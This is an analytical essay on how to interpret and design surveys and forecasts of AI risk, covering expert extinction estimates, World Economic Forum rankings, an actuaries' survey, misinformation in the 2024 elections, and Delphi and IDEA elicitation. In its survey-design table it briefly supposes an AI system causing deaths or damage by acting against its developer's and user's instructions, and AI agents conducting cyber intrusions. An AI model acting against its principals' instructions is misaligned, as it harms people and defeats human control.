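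The best-known forecasts of harm from AI cannot be checked in the near future. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. When asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, researchers gave a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Across these questions, 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher.

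The researchers also rated how much concern various nearer dangers deserved over the next 30 years. About 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents found these dangers likely, disastrous or both, which is also a problem with the Forum's severity scores.

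AI Digest came closer to testing forecasts of danger by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. Participants gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. They also gave a 40% chance of a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so nobody could score that forecast.

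Despite their name, these ratings measure capability. OpenAI's high rating meant that a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create such a weapon, whether or not anyone had tried. Epoch AI notes that many participants doubted that models would be able to give non-experts such help.

### What the biological risk study measured

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk is valuable because it separated what AI can do from the harm that might result. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters around the start of 2025. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

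Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in spring 2025, it already seemed to have done so. Epoch AI describes the result as experts and superforecasters "drastically underestimating uplift", meaning the help AI gives people who want to cause harm. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that participants underestimated how soon AI would answer virologists' questions. Growing a virus also takes manual skill, materials and months of failed attempts, so the test does not establish whether AI would enable a novice to do it.

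The experts' own figures show how far an error about capability should change an estimate of harm. Suppose that one of them gave a 10% chance that AI would reach the threshold by a certain year. The overall risk for that year would be

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.42%

Once AI has reached the test score, the first probability becomes 100% and the risk becomes 1.5%, more than three times as high. By their own reasoning, this expert underestimated the risk and should raise the estimate. But the new estimate depends on the 1.5% figure, which nobody has tested. The true risk may still be close to 0.3% if the test score makes little difference to what people can do in a laboratory, or well above 1.5% if AI removes the main obstacle.

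Safeguards can change how much harm AI does without affecting how fast it advances. The median expert thought that stronger protections on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk down to about 0.4%. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the speed of AI and roughly right about harm if governments and companies respond in time. But faster progress gives them less time to respond, which is a good reason to worry more.

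Estimates of the risk by a distant date should change less. If someone was already almost certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2100, expecting it sooner gives them little reason to change their estimate of the danger up to 2100, except that there is less time to prepare. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts seem either to have reasoned this way or not to have connected timing with risk. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but their two median estimates for extinction stayed at 5% and 10%. Their average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

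As with weapons of mass destruction, a quiet decade would hardly show which figure is right, because such a decade is 86% likely at a yearly risk of 1.5% and 97% likely at 0.3%. The same problem affects a larger disagreement, which the Forecasting Research Institute studied by bringing together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the worried group's estimate implies only about a 2% chance by 2030. The participants therefore looked for other questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds.

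## How to read a survey that ranks AI among the world's risks

Most forecasts of harm from AI can't be scored yet, so boards and officials usually see AI's place in a general risk ranking instead. A reader of the World Economic Forum's 2026 edition could truthfully report that experts ranked AI 5th, 8th or 30th among the world's risks. The following six questions, asked in order, help establish what such a rank means.

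1. What exactly did the survey call the risk, and what does the definition include?
2. Over what horizon did respondents judge it, and did they judge the danger to the world or to their own organisation?
3. Who answered?
4. When was the fieldwork?
5. Is a reported change absolute (a higher score) or only relative (a higher place)?
6. How far apart were the answers?

### AI in the Global Risks Reports of 2024 to 2026

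| Edition | Fieldwork | Coming year | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | September 2023 | No general entry for AI | 29th of 34 | 6th |
| 2025 | September to October 2024 | 13th | 31st of 33 | 6th |
| 2026 | August to September 2025 | 8th | 30th of 33 | 5th |

The entry is called "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and covers any negative consequence of advances in AI. The World Economic Forum discusses mass unemployment, loneliness, accidental wars and a gradual loss of human control in its 2026 chapter on the subject, so two respondents who both gave AI a 6 may have feared different things. Other entries also cover much of what people fear from AI, including misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment and armed conflict. Someone who expects criminals to use AI for hacking could reasonably score that danger under cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth for the two-year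 outlook, and give AI a low score.

AI rose from 30th place over two years to 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk in the 2026 edition. Respondents may think that AI will do more damage by 2036 because it will be more capable and more widely used, or they may think that serious harm will only begin after 2028. The survey can't distinguish these views, because a steady increase and a sudden disaster in 2035 could produce the same pair of scores. The difference matters to anyone setting a budget, since a steady increase would mean that some of the harm would come soon.

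Vagueness may also raise the ten-year score, because it is hard to rule anything out over a decade. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey expected all 33 risks to become more severe between the two horizons. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation. "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" is at least as vague, and in the 2026 edition it rose only from 33rd to 25th between the same horizons, so respondents evidently had something more specific in mind about AI.

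The World Economic Forum attributes the low two-year rank to respondents seeing AI risks as "still relatively distant" or as part of more current risks, such as war or misinformation. A year earlier, in *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (2025), the Forum had asked whether people were underestimating how soon AI would do harm. Experts have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, which gives that worry some support, although faster growth in ability doesn't necessarily mean earlier harm.

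The gap doesn't give a probability or a date, and it doesn't mean that respondents expect AI to be harmless until 2028. AI's average two-year score was 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 7, only half a point below the middle. It ranked 30th because respondents considered tariffs, wars and many other risks more severe.

AI's higher rank among long-term risks than among short-term risks also doesn't show that concern about AI has risen since the previous year, although journalists have read it that way. *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, a CNBC report by Brewer and Handley, said that AI had "soared higher and faster than any other" issue in the survey. The report compared 30th place among short-term risks, which it dated to the previous year, with 5th place among long-term risks in the latest ranking. Both ranks come from the same survey, conducted in 2025. Between the 2025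 and 2026 editions, AI rose by one place on each list.

A difference of one place in the ranking means very little. In the 2026 ten-year ranking, AI scored 5.28 in 5th place and geoeconomic confrontation scored 4.57 in 19th, a gap of about 0.05 points per place. AI's rise from 13th to 8th in the ranking for the coming year is more substantial, and respondents answered the same question both times, but AI's share in 2026 was still only 4%.

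Which risk is growing fastest can also depend on whether you compare ranks or scores. In the 2026 survey, AI climbed 25 places between the two horizons, while biodiversity loss climbed 24, from 26th to 2nd. But the Forum reports that biodiversity loss had the largest increase in score.

The spread of answers is more informative than the ranks. Over a two-year horizon, 9% of respondents gave AI a 6 or a 7. Over a ten-year horizon, about half did, and 28% gave it the maximum, but 16% still considered it a fairly minor risk, giving it a 3 or less. The survey also asked about the outlook for each category of risk, and respondents were most optimistic about technology, where 18% expected a calm or stable decade. Many respondents evidently worry about AI without expecting technology as a whole to turn out badly.

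The mix of respondents has also changed. Business people made up 48% of respondents in the 2024 edition and 38% in 2026, while academics rose from 19% to 24%. That change alone could slightly shift AI's rank between those editions.

In the Forum's 2025 Executive Opinion Survey, which asked business leaders about risks to their own countries, AI was among the top five risks for the next two years in 20 of 116 economies and first in three of them. Its average rank in South-Eastern Asia was fourth. Each leader picked five risks instead of scoring all of them, so a minority with strong views could raise AI's rank. Still, a government in South-Eastern Asia would be unwise to conclude from AI's 30th place in the global ranking that local companies aren't worried about it.

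The date of the fieldwork matters more for AI than for most risks because the technology changes quickly. By December 2026, the answers behind the 2026 edition were more than 14 months old.

### Six consultants and the actuaries' survey

The actuaries' survey of January 2026 defines AI risk almost exactly as the Forum does, but concerns the impact on the respondent's own organisation. Bean and Hall found that 8% of the senior respondents chose AI for 2026, the same share as chose cyber events, while 25% chose financial volatility. At consulting firms, 35% chose AI.

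The 35% of consultants who chose AI for 2026 amounts to about six people. The published percentages fit a group of roughly 113 senior respondents, 17 of whom worked for consulting firms. By the same estimate, about nine people in the whole group chose AI, so consultants supplied two-thirds of its votes. About 3% of the other respondents chose it.

Bean and Hall suggest that consulting firms feel the effects of AI first, because they sell software and professional advice. This is plausible, and the consultants may well be right about their own firms, since AI can already do some of the work clients pay them for. But an insurer can't infer from their answers that AI will be its largest problem in 2026. It could learn more by asking the consultants what they have seen.

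The result for three or more years ahead drew on a wider range of respondents. AI came first with 27% of the senior group, or about 30 people, only nine of them consultants. Without the consultants, AI would still have led, with about 22% against 16% for financial volatility. At property and liability insurers, AI tied for first with extreme weather, and at life insurers it tied with cyber events and demographic change, each with only about three votes.

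| Senior respondents choosing AI | For 2026 | For three or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 27% |
| Consulting firms | 35% | 53% |
| Life insurers | 6% | 19% |
| Property and liability insurers | Not in the top five | 18% |

Of the senior respondents who chose a technological risk, 76% stayed with that kind of risk for later years, compared with 24% of those who chose a geopolitical one. These shares also rest on small numbers, about 16 of 21 people and 7 of 29. In The Actuary, Hall describes technology as having the "highest persistence". That doesn't necessarily mean that people who worry about AI hold steadier opinions than people who worry about war and tariffs.

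The figures don't support that conclusion, because technological risks were a popular long-term choice with everybody. Some 34% of the whole senior group chose one for later years, while only 10% chose a geopolitical risk. Dividing each persistence figure by the share for the whole group gives

technological: 76% ÷ 34% ≈ 2.2

geopolitical: 24% ÷ 10% = 2.4

People who chose a geopolitical risk for 2026 were thus 2.4 times as likely as the average respondent to choose one for later years as well, slightly more than the 2.2 times for technology. The 76% also refers to the whole technology category, so someone who chose cyber events for 2026 and AI for later years counts as persistent despite naming two different risks.

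In January 2026 the survey's organisers replaced "disruptive technology" with "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes", which came first. The old category had ranked first among emerging risks in the 2024 results and third in the 2025 results. Hall told The Actuary that the organisers wanted more specific language. The change probably makes the answers easier to interpret, but it means that nobody can tell from the rankings how much concern about AI rose that year. The more familiar name may have attracted votes that the vaguer one didn't, while the new list's separate entry for other frontier technologies may have taken some votes that used to go to disruptive technology.

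### Misinformation in first place

In the World Economic Forum's ranking of global risks over the next two years, misinformation and disinformation rose from 16th place in the 2023 edition to first in January 2024, and stayed there in 2025. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) defined the risk, without mentioning AI, as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely and shifts public opinion "towards distrust in facts and authority".

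AI appeared in a different question. When asked to choose up to five likely crises for 2024, 53% of respondents included "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which put it second to extreme weather at 66%. IBTimes UK's *AI-Powered Misinformation Is The World's Biggest Short-Term Threat, Claims New Report* combined first place from one question with AI from the other. The Forum had encouraged this reading by writing that easy-to-use AI models had "already enabled an explosion in falsified information". It also warned that false content could undermine newly elected governments and lead to unrest, with close to three billion people due to vote over the next two years.

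Misinformation ranked first with an average score of only 4.7 out of 7, lower than the 5.28 that placed AI fifth in the 2026 ten-year ranking. About 16% of respondents gave misinformation the maximum score, while 24% gave it a 3 or less. Severity scores had fallen overall that year, so a risk could climb the ranking without scoring much higher than before. Business leaders asked about their own countries were less alarmed, except in India, where misinformation ranked first. It ranked sixth in the United States, eleventh in the United Kingdom and Mexico, and 22nd in South Africa, all of which were due to hold national elections within about a year.

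Several groups then studied AI's role in the 2024 elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI-generated fakes during the British general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that these had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

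These studies measured how many fakes circulated, what they were for and how far they spread, but none measured votes directly. The Turing researchers couldn't see private messages, *Wired*'s collection was incomplete, and Meta has an interest in reporting low figures. The evidence still makes a large effect on those elections unlikely. The Forum's own 2026 edition lists "The apocalypse that wasn't", an article on the subject by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, among its sources.

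The ranking may have followed headlines. Respondents answered in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, when newspapers were publishing many warnings about faked videos in the coming elections. False information was an old problem, and it is hard to find a measure of it that rose enough within a year to justify a jump of 15 places. Ceren Budak and colleagues argued in *Nature* in June 2024 that most people see little false content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who tend to seek it out.

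However, concern persisted even though India, Mexico, the European Union and the United Kingdom had all voted by the time respondents answered again in September and October 2024. The World Economic Forum noted in *Global Risks 2025* (2025) that concern had stayed high after the year of "super elections", and that it was becoming harder to tell AI-generated falsehoods from human ones. Respondents may have stayed concerned because they had seen harm that the studies missed, or because they had read another year of warnings and the American election was still to come.

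Defenders of the ranking can reply that counting fakes is the wrong test. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, also writing in *Nature* in June 2024, argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than its critics allow, and pointed to the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 American election. The damage built up over months of repetition, rather than from any single post, and ended in an attack on the Capitol. The Forum's definition is also about distrust and doesn't require anyone to swing an election.

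Fakes can also make genuine evidence easier to deny, a harm that a count of viral fakes would not include. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video.

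Romania's 2024 presidential election is probably the best single example in support of the ranking. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round that December after intelligence reports described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. But those reports mainly concerned networks of accounts and paid promotion, and AI fakes played at most a small part. The example therefore supports a warning about online manipulation much better than one about AI.

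Diffuse harm should eventually appear in slow-moving measures, such as surveys of trust. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time, and the share who do stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025. Trust in news is only part of "facts and authority", so this doesn't refute the ranking, but anyone defending the ranking ought to name some other measure that got worse.

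The World Economic Forum's 2024 survey ranked misinformation as the top risk for the next two years. If the ranking is read as a warning that AI fakes would decide elections or bring down new governments by January 2026, it was a false alarm. It can't be scored as a warning about growing distrust of facts and authority, because the Forum named neither a measure nor a threshold. The same respondents ranked AI itself 29th over those two years, which is another reason not to treat the misinformation ranking as a judgment about AI.

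### A checklist for readers

| Result | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI ranks high over ten years | Respondents expect more severe effects from AI than from most listed risks | That the harm is probable, or when it will come |
| AI ranks low over two years | Respondents put other risks first | That AI will do little harm in that time |
| AI ranks higher over ten years than over two | Respondents expect AI to matter more later | That concern has grown since the last survey |
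| AI rises a few places in a year | It gained slightly on its neighbours | That people fear it more, unless its score also rose |
| One small group ranks AI first | Those respondents may know something worth asking about | That their whole profession agrees |
| A new AI entry goes straight to first place | Respondents chose it over the rest of that list | That concern has risen since the old list |
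| A broad entry such as misinformation ranks first | Respondents worry about something within the definition | That they expect a particular event, or blame AI for it |

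## How to design a survey on AI risk that can be checked

Most AI risk rankings don't show how probable the harm is or when to expect it, because nobody asked the respondents. An organiser can fix this when writing the questionnaire, although nearly every improvement requires more money, reduces precision or takes more of the respondents' time.

### Purpose, and the need for near-term indicators

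Severity ratings are enough if the aim is to find out what people worry about. If a board or a ministry will use the answers to decide what to prepare for, the survey should also ask respondents for probabilities on questions whose outcomes can be checked later. One survey can include both, as long as the organiser publishes the results separately.

It is tempting to ask only about the worst case, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. But outcomes can hardly ever score the answers. Suppose one group of respondents puts the chance at 2% a year and another puts it at 10%. Their chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

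0.98^10 ≈ 0.82 and 0.90^10 ≈ 0.35

so a quiet decade favours the 2% group by only about 2.3 to 1 (0.82 ÷ 0.35). It would take about 35 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

Near-term indicators provide evidence much faster. Suppose two groups answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, with one group giving each event a 70% chance and the other 40%. If 14 of the 20 events happen, the odds in favour of the first group are about 39 to 1. The real evidence would be weaker, because this calculation assumes the events are independent and events in AI rarely are.

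People who forecast near-term events well may not forecast catastrophes well. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the same participants' accuracy for 2024, 2030 and 2050, but most of that evidence is decades away. Meanwhile, an organiser can choose indicators that lie on a plausible path to harm, such as break-ins by AI agents instead of scores in mathematics. The organiser can also ask respondents how much each indicator would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and drop any indicator that would change nobody's estimate.

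### Whom to ask, and who doesn't answer

A survey needs a defined population and a list of its members, so that others can see who is missing. Grace and colleagues chose people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Their invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. With 2,778 respondents, that could have cost up to $139,000.

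Of the people Grace and colleagues reached, 85% did not answer the survey. Of those who did, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The share among everyone reached could in principle be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large response bias. Researchers could check this further, and cheaply, by phoning a random hundred people who didn't answer and asking them that one question.

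Self-selected samples can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience gave a median probability of about 50% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median in an earlier survey of AI researchers was 5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered broad bands instead of letting people choose any number, and asked more than two years later.

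Many expert panels fall in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 specialists about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The others, about 40% of the panel, came through a public form and professional networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate for them. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. This kept out uninformed answers but left only 34 people eligible to rate environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own field.

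Surveying language models instead of people would save money, but it would probably add little independent evidence and would hide most of the disagreement among people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models one of the extinction questions from the researchers' survey. The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published surveys.

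### The list, and a way to name what it lacks

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. Some still overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon fits under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The severity scale covered harm to people, institutions and the environment but not to AI systems, so respondents interpreted the entry on the welfare of AI systems in different ways, and its low ratings don't measure its importance. An organiser can catch such problems by asking a few people to think aloud while they answer every item.

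No list of risks is complete, and respondents can't rank a risk that isn't on it. The actuaries include an "Other" entry, but in 2024 most of the votes for failed states came from write-in answers that the researchers had reclassified. The organiser should write the coding rules in advance and publish the original answers. Asking for people's main worries before they see the list is better still, because afterwards they are likely to think in its categories. At a minute per reply, coding a thousand replies would take each of two coders about 17 hours.

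In Rudolph's guide, the actuaries' questionnaire also has open-ended questions about leading indicators, the early signs that a risk is growing. Survey designers can use the answers to write resolvable questions for the survey's next edition.

### One vague entry, rewritten

The World Economic Forum's entry "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers any negative consequence for anyone. The table lists three resolvable questions and one conditional question to replace it in a survey conducted in spring 2027.

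| Subject | Question | Who decides | What the answer would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Will an attack that starts between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2029 cost British organisations at least £1 billion, with AI agents carrying out most of the intrusion? | The Cyber Monitoring Centre for the cost and the National Cyber Security Centre for the role of AI, by the end of 2029 | Whether respondents can judge how soon criminals or states will turn AI's abilities into large losses |
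| Jobs | Will unemployment among American graduates aged 25 and over average at least 5% in any three consecutive months from July 2027 to December 2029? | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Whether fears for office jobs come true within three years |
| Loss of control | Between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2030, will an AI system other than a vehicle cause a death or $100 million in damage by acting against its developer's and user's instructions? | A court, an official investigation or the developer's own admission, by 30 June 2031 | Whether respondents are too relaxed or too alarmed about AI that ignores instructions |
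| Conditional | Will an attack like the one in the first row start between 1 July 2028 and 30 June 2030 if, by then, AI can do software tasks that take an expert 160 hours? And if it can't? | METR for the condition (80% success, published by 30 June 2028), and the two British centres for the attack, by the end of 2030 | Whether people disagree about AI's progress or about its consequences |

The cost threshold for the cyber attack is realistic. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. The second half of the question is harder to check, because officials may never say publicly how the attackers worked. The answer could then be "no" just because the agency stayed silent. Adding a separate question about the cost alone would show which half was not met.

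The jobs question can be scored from an excellent source, but a rise in graduate unemployment would be weak evidence that AI caused it. The rate came close to 5% after the financial crisis and passed it in 2020, and AI caused neither rise. If it reaches 5% again, the scorer should check whether unemployment among people without degrees has risen as much. A rise among graduates alone would be stronger evidence of AI's effect.

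Without the exception for vehicles, a fatal crash by a driverless car could settle the question about loss of control. Even with the exception, respondents may consider the event so unlikely that a "no" would provide almost no information. The checklist in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) would count this as a fault, because the answer should not be almost certain in advance, further research should be able to change the forecast, and there should be something to learn before the deadline. The question still belongs in the survey because it is closest to the catastrophe that worries people most, but a survey made up of such questions could hardly be scored.

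The conditional question follows the method of Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company staff, superforecasters and others to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to estimate the probability of each scenario. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance.

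A single overall probability can hide such a disagreement. Suppose that one respondent gives the METR condition an 80% chance and the attack a 10% chance if it is met, or 5% if not. Another gives the condition a 20% chance and the attack 37% or 2%. Both arrive at the same overall figure:

0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 5% = 9%

0.20 × 37% + 0.80 × 2% ≈ 9%

Both respondents forecast 9%, but if METR reports that AI has met the condition, the first respondent's estimate barely changes, while the second's quadruples. A reader who saw only the 9% forecasts would miss this difference. The scorer can test only one of each person's two conditional forecasts, the one whose condition turns out to hold.

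Questions that are conditional on a policy need more care. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government makes masks compulsory. A respondent who believes that masks save lives may still forecast more deaths with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. The same problem would affect a question about AI accidents "if Congress passes a strict law", since a bad accident might be the reason for the law. The paper recommends asking respondents to assume that the policy takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged.

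### Small changes of wording

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the same questions. Asking for a year instead of a probability cut the expected wait for human-level AI from 34 years to 17. Earlier surveys in the series had also found a shorter wait when they asked for a year. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both formats with AI researchers.

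The gap of about 70 years between the forecast dates for "every task" and "every occupation" is harder to interpret, because the two versions differed in several ways. Respondents to the version about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only respondents to the version about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. An organiser who wants to know why wording affects the answers should change one thing at a time between versions.

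The questions about extinction came closer to that standard. Each respondent saw one of three versions.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
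| The first version, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in the smaller 2022 survey. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference, so respondents either expected nearly all of the danger to fall within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

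An experiment with American college graduates, run alongside the 2022 tournament, found a far larger effect. When the question about extinction from AI gave the odds of various unlikely events as examples, answers fell by a factor of almost a million. People asked for a percentage tend to write a whole number, and 1% is already a high probability for the end of humanity. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to their respondents to some degree, though expertise may reduce it. This is worth testing with experts, because a median of 5% is much less informative if a different answer format would have produced 0.01%.

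### The scale

When a survey asks for severity scores from 1 to 7, each respondent decides what a 6 means. Saeri and colleagues instead defined five levels of harm and asked each respondent to divide 100 points among them, for example by putting 60 on "substantial", 10 on "catastrophic" and the rest on other levels. This takes longer than ticking a box, but it shows how unsure each respondent is and gives a probability for each level.

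Their definition of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. These harms are very unequal. Even if a life is worth only $1 million, far less than American regulators assume, a million deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion no longer fit any level of harm. A scorer would also need to know which kind of harm each respondent had in mind. Asking for separate probabilities of deaths and financial losses would solve this, but it would require more questions.

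The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody added further safeguards. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.01% to 0.35%. But one of those tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, so we can't tell from these figures how far the groups disagree.

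### Timing, and four defences against recency bias

With deadlines one to three years away, the organiser can publish some scores while readers still remember the survey. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI assessed had only one year between questions and results. A few longer-term questions are still worth including, because planners need them and somebody may score them later.

The first defence against recency bias is a fixed panel of people who answer every time. When people differ greatly from one another but each answers fairly consistently, a panel measures change much more precisely than new samples do. If the correlation between members' answers in two waves is 0.8, the panel is as precise as separate samples five times as large. The main difficulty is keeping members. Of Saeri's 272 experts, 79% completed all three rounds within about three months. According to a comment on the Forecasting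 Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the 2022 tournament, which demanded far more work. A panel that loses a fifth of its members every year keeps only 41% after four years. Taking part may also make members unusual, since people who answer questions about AI every month probably read more about it. Adding some new members each year lets the organiser check for this by comparing them with the old ones.

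Running the survey at several times of year shows how much the answers depend on the latest news, as the actuaries found when they repeated theirs in May 2025. Four full surveys cost nearly four times as much as one. Splitting one survey's respondents into four groups, one for each season, adds little cost but doubles the margin of error for each season.

Respondents might also rely less on headlines if they saw base rates, such as the number of cyber attacks above £1 billion in the past ten years. But they might simply copy the number, and an outdated starting figure misled forecasters in two of the AI surveys, so only a randomly chosen half should see the base rates. Showing them adds almost nothing to the survey's cost, but detecting the effect requires many respondents. If answers vary as much as the AI researchers' did on extinction, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points,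 the survey could detect an average difference of about three points with 500 respondents in each group, but only a difference of nine points or more with 50 in each.

Absolute ratings prevent a new crisis from pushing other risks down just because respondents have run out of votes. Saeri and colleagues asked respondents both to name their top three concerns and to rate severity. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common choice but ranked 20th for severity. The format may not fully explain the gap, because everyone chose from all 24 concerns but rated severity only in their own fields. Absolute ratings take longer, and people who are tired or in a hurry may give every risk the same score. At ten seconds each, 33 ratings take more than five minutes for each time horizon.

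### Rounds of discussion: Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They first answer alone and give their reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This can be repeated for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or admit a mistake. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and showed participants anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers.

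In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than a simple average of individual answers. But people may move towards the majority even when it is wrong, so agreement in the last round is not evidence of accuracy. Discussion may also change very little, as in the 2022 tournament, where few participants changed their minds despite payments for persuading others. One recalled in a comment that replies often took more than a week, and that by then they had forgotten the original reasoning. An organiser should publish the answers from both the first and last rounds, so that a scorer can check later whether discussion helped.

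The IDEA protocol is a variant whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI:

1. Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. The organiser collects the estimates, and the group discusses where they differ and why.
3. Each expert makes a second, private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
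4. The organiser combines the second estimates.

The experts don't have to agree in their discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion serves to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. In that study, cybersecurity specialists saw the hardest hacking task an imaginary AI model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to link test scores to risk.

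Each estimate in IDEA has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. The organiser can then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert gives a best guess of 20%, a range of 10% to 30% and a confidence of 60%, a simple conversion to 90% multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 60, giving 5% to 35%. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

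In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 participants 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef and checking their estimates once the answers were known. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones. Both improved after discussion, although some of that improvement may have come from participants thinking again. The test doesn't show that discussion improves estimates of events that have never happened.

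The method also takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on small companies that required each expert to provide 50 sets of estimates and reasons over two rounds, a commitment of weeks or months. This is feasible for a dozen paid specialists but not for a thousand volunteers. Several research groups have tried language models as a cheaper alternative to expert panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were more positive.

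### Combining the answers, and Cooke's weights

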